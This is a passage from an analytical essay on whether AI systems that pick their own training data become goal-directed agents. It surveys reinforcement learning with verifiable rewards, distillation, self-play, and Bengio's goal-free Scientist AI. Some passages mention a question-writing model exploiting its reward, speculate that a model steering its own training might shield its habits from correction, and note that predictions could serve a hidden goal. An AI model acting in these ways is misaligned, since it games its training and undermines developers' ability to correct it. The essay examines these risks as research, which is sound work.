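Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's experience in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match the images with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

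The network was a passive learner, but the child's head movements had determined where the camera pointed, so its position was much like that of a yoked partner in the experiments on active learning. It learned a modest set of nouns, which shows that a learner can acquire them without doing the looking itself. Comparing it with a network trained on footage from a camera fixed to the wall would reveal more about the value of the child's choices.

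Choice is only one possible explanation for the child's efficiency. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. Dupoux and colleagues add that no animal starts from a random network, because evolution has already shaped its nervous system to learn certain things quickly. Children differ from language models in all of these ways, so comparing the two can't show how much choice contributes.

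### Practising on problems a computer can check

After pretraining, developers can train a model on its own attempts at problems. The most common method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In DeepSeek's version, the model answers a question 16 separate times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a simple program compares each final answer with the known correct one. For programming problems, the computer runs the model's code against a set of tests.

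Leaving aside a small reward for using the right format, each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The training procedure then scores every attempt against the others on the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it scores 3.9. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. It then repeats this with new questions. DeepSeek used 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million attempts in all.

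The model learns from its own attempts at questions that engineers choose. It therefore doesn't select its data, but the attempts change as the model does. When it starts making a new kind of mistake, that mistake appears in the next batch of attempts, and training discourages it.

The formula also provides some of the fit that P1 describes. If all 16 attempts at a question succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the question has no effect on what the model learns from rewards. The model therefore learns from rewards only on questions where some attempts succeed and others fail, and nobody has to select those questions.

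DeepSeek first tried this method with no worked solutions for the model to copy. The resulting model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when its most common answer across several attempts was counted. Its answers also grew longer and, without being shown how, it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches when one failed.

The increase came from reinforcement learning alone, but pretraining made it possible. DeepSeek notes that the web pages in its collection included a great deal of mathematical reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its earlier attempts with smaller base models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Size may not be the whole explanation, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised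 in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME after practice, compared with 7.9% for an earlier version trained to follow instructions.

### Copying a model that has practised

DeepSeek later built R1 using reinforcement learning and worked examples, and collected 800,000 of the model's answers. It then compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. It trained one version with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and trained the other only to reproduce R1's answers, which is a form of distillation.

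| Test (one attempt per problem) | After its own practice | After copying R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Copying even a small number of solutions can improve a model more than practising on many problems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a model trained to copy 920 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems, with no attempt to pick the best ones. It did better than three published models that started from the same base model and practised on tens of thousands of problems.

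This is strong evidence against P2 for a learner that is behind the best existing system. The copying model learned passively, with no influence over which problems R1 solved or how, and it beat a model that learned from its own attempts. It also did much better than the passive programs in the tandem experiment, probably because pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed and R1's answers showed it how to use that knowledge.

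But R1 could supply good answers only because it had first trained at length on its own attempts, and the distilled model still scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. As with the chess network that learned from Stockfish, distillation passed on an existing capability instead of creating a new one.

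### Does practice add abilities?

Practice may not create new abilities either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to find answers it could already produce. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on a problem is *p* each time, then

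pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An imaginary exam with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The base model has a 10% chance of solving the first problem and a 2% chance of solving the second. After practice, it has a 90% chance of solving the first but never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, practice raises its average score from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems and the practised model only the first.

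Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Practised models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

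Practice might fail to extend a model's range because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a thousand, 16 attempts will all fail 98.4% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address this by giving models a little help with hard problems. In each of three rounds, they found ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. They gave the model a teacher model's worked solutions, then let it practise. Across five models, ordinary practice lowered pass@256 by half a percentage point on average, while practice with this help raised it by 9.8 points.

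Some models have learned to do things they almost certainly couldn't do before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its pretraining text. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, since there were none to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Progress soon stalled, but by then the model occasionally produced a complete solution. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

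The model could also handle harder versions of some tasks and combine skills it had learned separately, but it did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Similarly, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that had to find its way through mazes shown as pictures. Before training, it never solved the longer mazes, even in 512 attempts. Afterwards, it could manage routes of about six steps instead of two.

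These findings are fairly easy to reconcile. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that practice first strengthens the solutions a model already tends to produce, which narrows its range, and that longer training can then bring out promising solutions that were rare at the start. Reaching that second stage probably depends on having some intermediate success to build on. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers supplied this by giving partial credit, and in Cai's experiment, a teacher model supplied it. So the best evidence that practice can add abilities comes from experiments in which curators also made an important contribution.

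Whether practice only "sharpens" existing abilities may also matter less than it seems. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts if errors were independent and it couldn't correct them. At 99% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. A user would reasonably regard that as a new ability, although the model could already perform every step. A correct answer among 255 wrong ones is also useful only to someone who can recognise it.

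### What is special about a model's own attempts

Training a model on its own behaviour also does less damage to what the model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models new tasks either by reinforcement learning or by having them copy supplied answers. The tasks included mathematics, science questions, using software tools and, for a robot model, picking up a can. When both methods reached the same level on the new task, the models that had copied answers had lost more of their earlier abilities.

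Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the loss from how far training had changed the model's behaviour on the new task. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x*, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Reinforcement learning tends to keep it small because the model can only strengthen answers that it already gives sometimes. Supplied answers may be equally good but written in a way the model would never have used, so copying them changes it more.

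To find out whether the model had to produce the training data itself, the researchers built a small test in which a network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so each image had several correct labels. The researchers calculated which set of correct labels would change the network least and trained it to copy them. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A network that copied the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as the one it copied.

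This supports P1 and counts against P2. The data had to suit the particular learner, but a curator who knew the learner well enough could supply them. Nobody can calculate the ideal answers this way for a large language model, so the practical solution is to let the model write its own.

In a related method, on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. In ordinary distillation, the student instead learns to copy text the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, with the teacher model in place of the human expert. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took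 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

The teacher gives the student far more information about each mistake than a single mark of right or wrong would. P2 is half right for this method, as it is for DAgger.

### Models that write their own problems

People chose the problems in all of this training, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own. It wrote a short program and an input, and a computer ran the program to find the output. The model then had to work out the output from the program and input, or find an input that would make the program produce that output. In a third kind of task, it had to reconstruct a program from examples of the program's inputs and outputs.

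The model earned reward for solving these tasks and also for setting good ones. If it solved a proposed task in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task was

1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1, and otherwise 0

A task that the model solved once in eight attempts earned a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solved earned nothing. The reward measured difficulty rather than learning progress, so a task that depended on a coin toss would have kept earning it. The researchers guarded against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differed.

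After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model that had practised on problems people had collected. Larger models gained more. Self-written tasks didn't always do better than collected problems, though. With Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, they raised the average from 16.0% to 19.2%, while collected mathematics problems raised it to 20.5%.

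Absolute Zero relies on a computer to check answers by running the tasks. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't use this check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that the challenger earns reward when the solver is uncertain and loses some for repeating itself. The solver treats its own most common answer as correct. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by about 6.5 points, but as the questions got harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

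Many such systems improve for a while and then stall or get worse. *R-Diverse* (2026) traces some of these failures to questions that look varied but call for the same few skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) presents evidence that the question-writer sometimes learns to exploit its reward. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play keeps working only if each round contains more for the model to learn, and they recommend adding new material from outside. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that collapse is the normal result unless something controls which data enter training and ties the rewards to reality.

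*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept a training loop going for longer by training the judge as well as the solver. The judge is a model that scores responses, which the system needs because it also handles tasks with no single right answer. A judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its own biases, so Chu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to several smaller questions should usually beat one written in a single go. The solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with got worse after two. On average, it finished 4.2 points ahead of a competing system on checkable tasks and 8.0 points ahead on the others.

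A model can also learn by rewriting material that someone gives it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on a passage, trained it on the notes, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The model was rewarded for notes that improved its score, so it learned to write more useful ones. The system, SEAL, answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, led to 46.3%. The model's own notes therefore worked slightly better than the stronger model's, but GPT-4.1 had not been trained to write notes for this model. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher could be trained in the same way.

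In a second experiment, SEAL chose its own training settings for visual puzzles and succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. The experiment used only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model of this kind could solve them with the right settings.

| System | What the model produces | How the system judges it | What people supplied |
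|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | By running the program | Base model, three kinds of task, reward rule |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | By majority vote | Base model, subject, reward rule |
| SEAL | Notes or training settings | By later test scores | Passages, questions, puzzles, tools |
| J-Zero | Tasks with and without a single answer | With a judge that keeps learning | Base model, an already trained judge, rules for ranking answers |

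None of these systems started from nothing or decided for itself what would count as success. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that recent methods tend to remove one part of the human design at a time. These systems still go further toward P2 than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner supplies both the tasks and the attempts.

It isn't clear that the learner has to write the tasks, either. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the task-writer unchanged and gives more weight to the tasks that the current solver finds difficult. Other systems rely on outside material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine to help a model write and answer research questions, and matches models that learned from questions written by people. In *BenchEvolver* (2026), a model makes existing programming problems harder, and training works best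 on a mix of the original and harder versions. These results suggest that a model benefits from writing its own problems but shouldn't rely on them entirely.

### Two views of what comes next

Silver and Sutton expect experience to become by far the largest source of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they describe agents that would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through computers and instruments as well as text, and get their rewards from measurable results in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Such agents could also learn to reason in ways that people don't. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained to imitate human thought 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, and that getting beyond them took experiments that contradicted the theory.

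That is a good argument for experiments, but as with the biologist's genes, it leaves open who should run them.

Dupoux and colleagues give observation a larger role. They divide learning into System A, which learns to predict from what it observes, and System B, which learns by acting toward a goal. System A can learn from huge datasets, but it has no way to determine which data it needs next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a well-defined reward. Each could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A could predict the results of actions so that System B wouldn't have to try them all, and System B could find informative data for System A.

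A third component, System M, would do what engineers do now, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to determine when to observe, when to act, which memories to replay and what to learn from. An infant does something similar when it looks longest at events of medium complexity. Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing System M's basic rules in advance, much as evolution has fixed some of an infant's preferences. To find good rules, they would use an outer process resembling evolution, trying different starting designs and keeping those that went on to learn well.

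In this design the learner chooses its own data, but it follows rules it did not create. Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Their main argument is that a model can't adapt once it is in use, because its parameters stay fixed while the world changes. This is a reasonable argument for learners that choose their own data in unfamiliar surroundings, but it gives weaker support to the claim that high capability requires them, since the assembly-line training they criticise has continued to produce rapid improvements.

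### Capability in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This task length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mainly software tasks. METR also found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

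On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

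No collection of human text contained this proof, so systems that begin with pretraining can go beyond what people already know. In March, Dupoux and colleagues, citing Silver and Sutton, had listed an inability to learn beyond current human knowledge among the concerns about language models. But they attributed this to a lack of interaction with the environment, and the leading models no longer learn only from collected text. The proof therefore doesn't show that a purely passive learner could have found it.

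It doesn't show that practice was essential either. DeepSeek published its models' scores at each stage of training, so we can say how much reinforcement learning added. Nothing as detailed appears to be public for the model behind the proof. Much of that model's mathematical skill probably came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, especially as Lean can check any number of attempted proofs automatically, but this is an inference from how other models learned.

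A model can also experiment while working on a problem. It can try an idea, check it and try another without any change to its parameters, much as Lampinen's passively trained network could experiment in a new world. The proof may be partly due to this kind of search and partly to Alpöge's guidance. To separate these contributions from that of reinforcement learning, someone would have to give the same problem, tools and time to versions of the model trained with and without it.

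## Whether choosing data makes a system an agent

Language models that write their own exercises choose some of their own data, and so do robots that practise whatever they are learning fastest. According to P3, such a system is an agent or becomes one. If P3 is wrong, developers could get the benefits of well-chosen data without building systems that pursue goals.

### The parts of agency

Agency in P3's sense is the planned pursuit of a goal. It has several parts, and a system can have some of them without the others. A system has a goal if it ranks some outcomes above others, and it plans if it takes a step now because of what that step makes possible later. It affects the world if its outputs change things outside its own computations. For learners, it also matters whether the system picks actions for their effect on what it will later know or be able to do.

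Some definitions of agency require very little. The one in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) doesn't involve reasons, intentions or consciousness. An agent needs control over its actions, and Räz argues that it can acquire control only by learning. His example is a small program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows a left or right arrow before each move, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program responds at random, but each successful block makes that response more likely. Räz treats this as a rudimentary degree of agency.

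His thesis that nothing can be an agent without learning doesn't support P3, because it may still be possible to learn, or to choose data, without being an agent. The program in his example doesn't even choose its data, since the attacker picks the next arrow.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees. They list seven basic capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to settle has them to a low degree overall, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when dust builds up.

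Chai and Railton also write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". They argue that any action based on an expectation tests it, because the outcome may differ from what was expected. That supports the second claim, but P3 depends on the first, that inquiry is a form of agency.

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter standard for agency, which they divide into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one state of the world to another when all else is equal). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

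The definition of "agent" changes what P3 would establish. If a vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, P3 is probably true, but then the argument about competition shows only that we will get more systems at least as agentic as vacuum cleaners. To support a worrying conclusion, P3 has to hold for systems that plan toward goals.

### Five systems that choose data

| System | Goal | Plans several steps | Affects the world | Stake in its own learning | Agent? |
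|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that requests the label it is least sure of | No | No | Barely | No | No |
| Engineer's automatic schedule of training data | The engineer's | Usually not | No | No, because another system learns | No |
| Robot that earns reward for learning progress | Yes | Depends on its design | Yes | Yes | Only if it plans |
| Model that writes exercises for a separate training process | Set by its reward | Not from one round to the next | Mainly by changing its own later versions | Depends on its reward | Borderline |
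| System that plans months of laboratory work | Yes, set by people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it carries out its plans |

The label-requesting program doesn't estimate how an answer will affect it. If an engineer deleted the code that trains it on the answers, it would keep making requests by the same rule. A version that scores requests by expected information gain estimates how an answer would change its probabilities, so in a limited sense it chooses requests for what it will learn. But it looks only one step ahead and has no preference about which answer it gets.

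In the second case, the goal belongs to the engineer, and the model in training makes no choices. An engineer could make this system an agent by training the scheduler with reinforcement learning and rewarding it for the model's final accuracy. The scheduler might then show the model examples of little immediate use because they make later ones more useful. That would be planning toward a goal, though in an environment containing only a dataset and a model.

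A small change could make Oudeyer's robot dog an agent whose goal is its own learning. The robot chose each action using only the learning progress predicted from that action. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to setting γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, so the robot might spend a long time clearing a path to an unfamiliar toy.

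Models that write their own exercises are harder to classify. Absolute Zero earns reward for writing tasks that are difficult for it now, while SEAL earns reward for writing notes that improve its later test scores, so SEAL's reward depends more directly on its own learning. In both systems the reward comes from a single round, so training doesn't encourage the model to accept a worse result now for a better one later. If developers instead based the reward on the model's ability after 50 rounds, they would be training it to steer its own development. It might also learn to write exercises that protect some of its habits from change, though this is speculation.

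A system that plans months of laboratory work can have every part of agency. Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that such discovery needs systems that reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to begin the next cycle. In Zitnik's proposal, though, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Whether the same software is part of an agent or only an adviser could therefore depend on whether people in the laboratory can refuse its next step.

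In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that AI companies present such systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, while critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration. This dispute is partly about credit, but to apply P3 we would need to know who decided what the system did next.

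In these five cases, a system becomes an agent when it plans toward a goal. Choosing data sometimes requires that and sometimes doesn't.

### Why agents seek information

The reverse of P3, that agents have reason to choose their data, is easy to prove. The statistician I. J. Good did so in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and you may decline. Without information, accepting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, the same as declining. If you can look at the coin first, you accept on heads and decline on tails, which is worth

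0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

In general, let U(a, s) be the value of action *a* if the world is in state *s*. The best that an uninformed decision-maker can expect is

V₀ = max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a, s)

If it first sees a result *d*, it can choose a different action for each result, so it can expect

V₁ = Σ_d P(d) max_a Σ_s P(s | d) U(a, s)

Call the best uninformed action a₀. It is still available after every result, so the best informed action is always at least as good by the decision-maker's updated probabilities. Therefore

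V₁ ≥ Σ_d P(d) Σ_s P(s | d) U(a₀, s) = Σ_s P(s) U(a₀, s) = V₀

The first equality holds because averaging the updated probabilities over all possible results gives back the original ones.

The proof assumes that the information is free, that getting it doesn't change the situation, and that the decision-maker updates its probabilities correctly. If looking at the coin costs more than 0.5, looking isn't worthwhile. If the person offering the bet knows you can look, they will probably withdraw the offer. Information also has no value unless some result would change your decision, so looking would be worth nothing if you had to take the bet.

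Agents with very different goals therefore have a reason to gather information. Bengio and colleagues count knowledge of one's environment as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve almost any other goal.

A system can gather information without being an agent, as the same bet shows. A rule that ranks observations by expected information gain scores seeing the coin at one bit whether the bet is optional, compulsory or not on offer. A gambler would pay up to 0.5 to see the coin if the bet is optional, and nothing otherwise. The rule selects information without pursuing any goal that the information would serve.

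This suggests that we could test a real system by changing what an answer is useful for and seeing whether the system's questions change. The test would miss an agent whose goal is information itself, such as the robot that plans for its own learning progress. We could detect such an agent by checking whether it accepts learning less now to learn more later.

### Arguments that choosing data leads to agency anyway

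Even if P3 isn't true by definition, it might hold for every system capable enough to matter. One argument is that useful exploration needs long plans. Suppose an informative experiment requires a new strain of mouse that takes six months to breed, and the breeding itself teaches nothing. A system using a one-step rule would score the breeding at zero and never start it. A system that plans ahead for information would start it, and such planning is agency by the definition above. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this behaviour deep exploration.

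The argument is strong where getting good data takes preparation, but much weaker where a learner can ask for any test at any time, as when it requests labels. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause proved in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011) that if tests have diminishing returns in a precise sense, picking the best next test each time achieves at least 63% of what the best plan would achieve with the same number of tests. Even when somebody has to plan six months ahead, the scientists could do the planning instead of the learner.

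Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, treats the search for information as part of all action. In a common version, an agent compares possible courses of action π by their expected free energy and prefers the lowest:

G(π) = −E[ log P(o) ] − E[ information gain about s ]

Here *o* stands for what the agent will observe and *s* for the hidden state of the world. The theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so P(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, such as a normal body temperature. An action can score well by bringing about something the agent prefers, by being informative, or both.

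The formula doesn't show that choosing data and pursuing goals must go together, though they always would if it described every learner that chooses its data. If a system prefers all observations equally, the first term is the same for every action, and only the information term affects its choice. The theory also assumes a system that compares courses of action, which is much of what P3 is supposed to establish. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley dispute that the information term follows from the theory's basic principle. They argue that the natural way to extend the principle to future observations discourages exploration.

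*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that strong general learning ends in the pursuit of goals. Its main example is a program that learns platform games. If only the height of its jump varies from level to level, the program can measure the height and adjust in a fixed way. But if jumping sometimes also fires a shot, and levels contain fragile vases, enemies and spiked ceilings, there are too many combinations to memorise. The program then has to work out new responses, and it needs an internal measure of success to tell good ones from bad. Trying out responses in a model of the level is safer than trying them in the level itself, and searching the model for a winning sequence of moves is planning. According to the essay, planning gradually takes over from the program's fixed habits because it copes better with new situations.

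The essay calls itself "highly speculative", and nobody has observed the process it describes. Its most convincing step is that a very general learner needs some measure of success, but that measure doesn't have to be about the world. A system built for prediction could search for theories that fit a fixed dataset, and no action in the world would improve the fit. The measure can also come with each task, as it did for Lampinen's network, which received a new goal in each world. So the argument applies best to systems that must act well in unfamiliar places, and developers already intend those to be agents.

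Lampinen's network also shows that training a system on data it didn't choose doesn't prevent it from becoming an agent, since the network learned passively and still experimented in pursuit of a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't goal-directed, but that the model can become part of an agent when a program keeps giving it a goal and carrying out its answers.

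### An AI that ranks experiments

The main counter-proposal to P3 is Bengio's goal-free Scientist AI. LawZero, which is developing it, holds that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, a world model proposes theories about causes and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

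A theory that takes ten more bits to state gets the same weight only if it makes the data 1,024 times more probable. A second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the competing theories' predictions. It outputs probabilities and keeps no memory between questions.

To find a useful experiment, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts. From many such simulations, a network learns to estimate how much information each experiment would provide. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and 10% under the other, while experiment B has a 60% chance under one and 40% under the other. A would provide an average of 0.53 bits of information and B 0.03, so the system would propose A more often. A separate check would reject dangerous experiments, people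 would carry out the others, and the results would go into the dataset.

Of the five cases, this is closer to the label-requesting program than to the system that runs a laboratory. It scores experiments but has no preference about their results, and people carry them out. As in the bet, the score doesn't measure usefulness. An experiment that settles a trivial question can earn as many bits as one that settles whether a drug works, so people have to specify which theories matter.

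Long research programmes are a harder problem for the design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the system for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because choosing plans likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

Even plain predictions can affect the world. If an influential system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. If a prediction that the bank is safe would also come true, accuracy alone doesn't determine which answer to give, and the choice could serve a hidden goal. The 2025 design would avoid this by having the system predict what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world.

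### LawZero's progress since 2025

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the design into a formal argument. Their training data separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The dataset stays fixed during each training run, and no part of the training rewards a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can therefore reduce its error only by predicting better, not by making the world easier to predict.

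Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor dangerous enough to cause a specified harm despite a safety check on its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by how inaccurate they are and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be

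0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single misunderstanding about mental illness could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once, and the share might then be close to 1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how errors cluster in real networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, though tests could show that a proposed value of R is too low.

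They also respond to the objection that a competitive AI has to experiment, use tools and adapt. They propose keeping the predictor free of goals and putting any necessary agency in separate, inspectable code or in the people who use the predictor. The predictor could still learn from new experiments, because their results can enter the dataset for a later training run. But the proof would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own interactions. The design is therefore compatible with P1, since people can collect well-chosen data for the predictor. It would face a serious problem if P2 were true of own-behaviour data, though the evidence for that comes mostly from systems that learn to act, which a predictor doesn't have to do.

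The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build around the predictor, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and other parts of the system would provide independent verification and operational controls.

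LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that labels the training data must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm for that step and leaves experimental validation to future work. The case that such a system would be safe is therefore more developed than the case that it would be as capable as an agent.

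The training rules would also prevent developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by measuring how well each one did after release, because even that would let the consequences of its answers influence which version they keep.

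## Whether competition for capability produces agents regardless of intent

A developer who follows LawZero's training rules gives up a source of feedback that its rivals can still use. P4 is the premise that such competition pushes developers toward building agents, whatever they intend. People were debating this premise well before language models could do much.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

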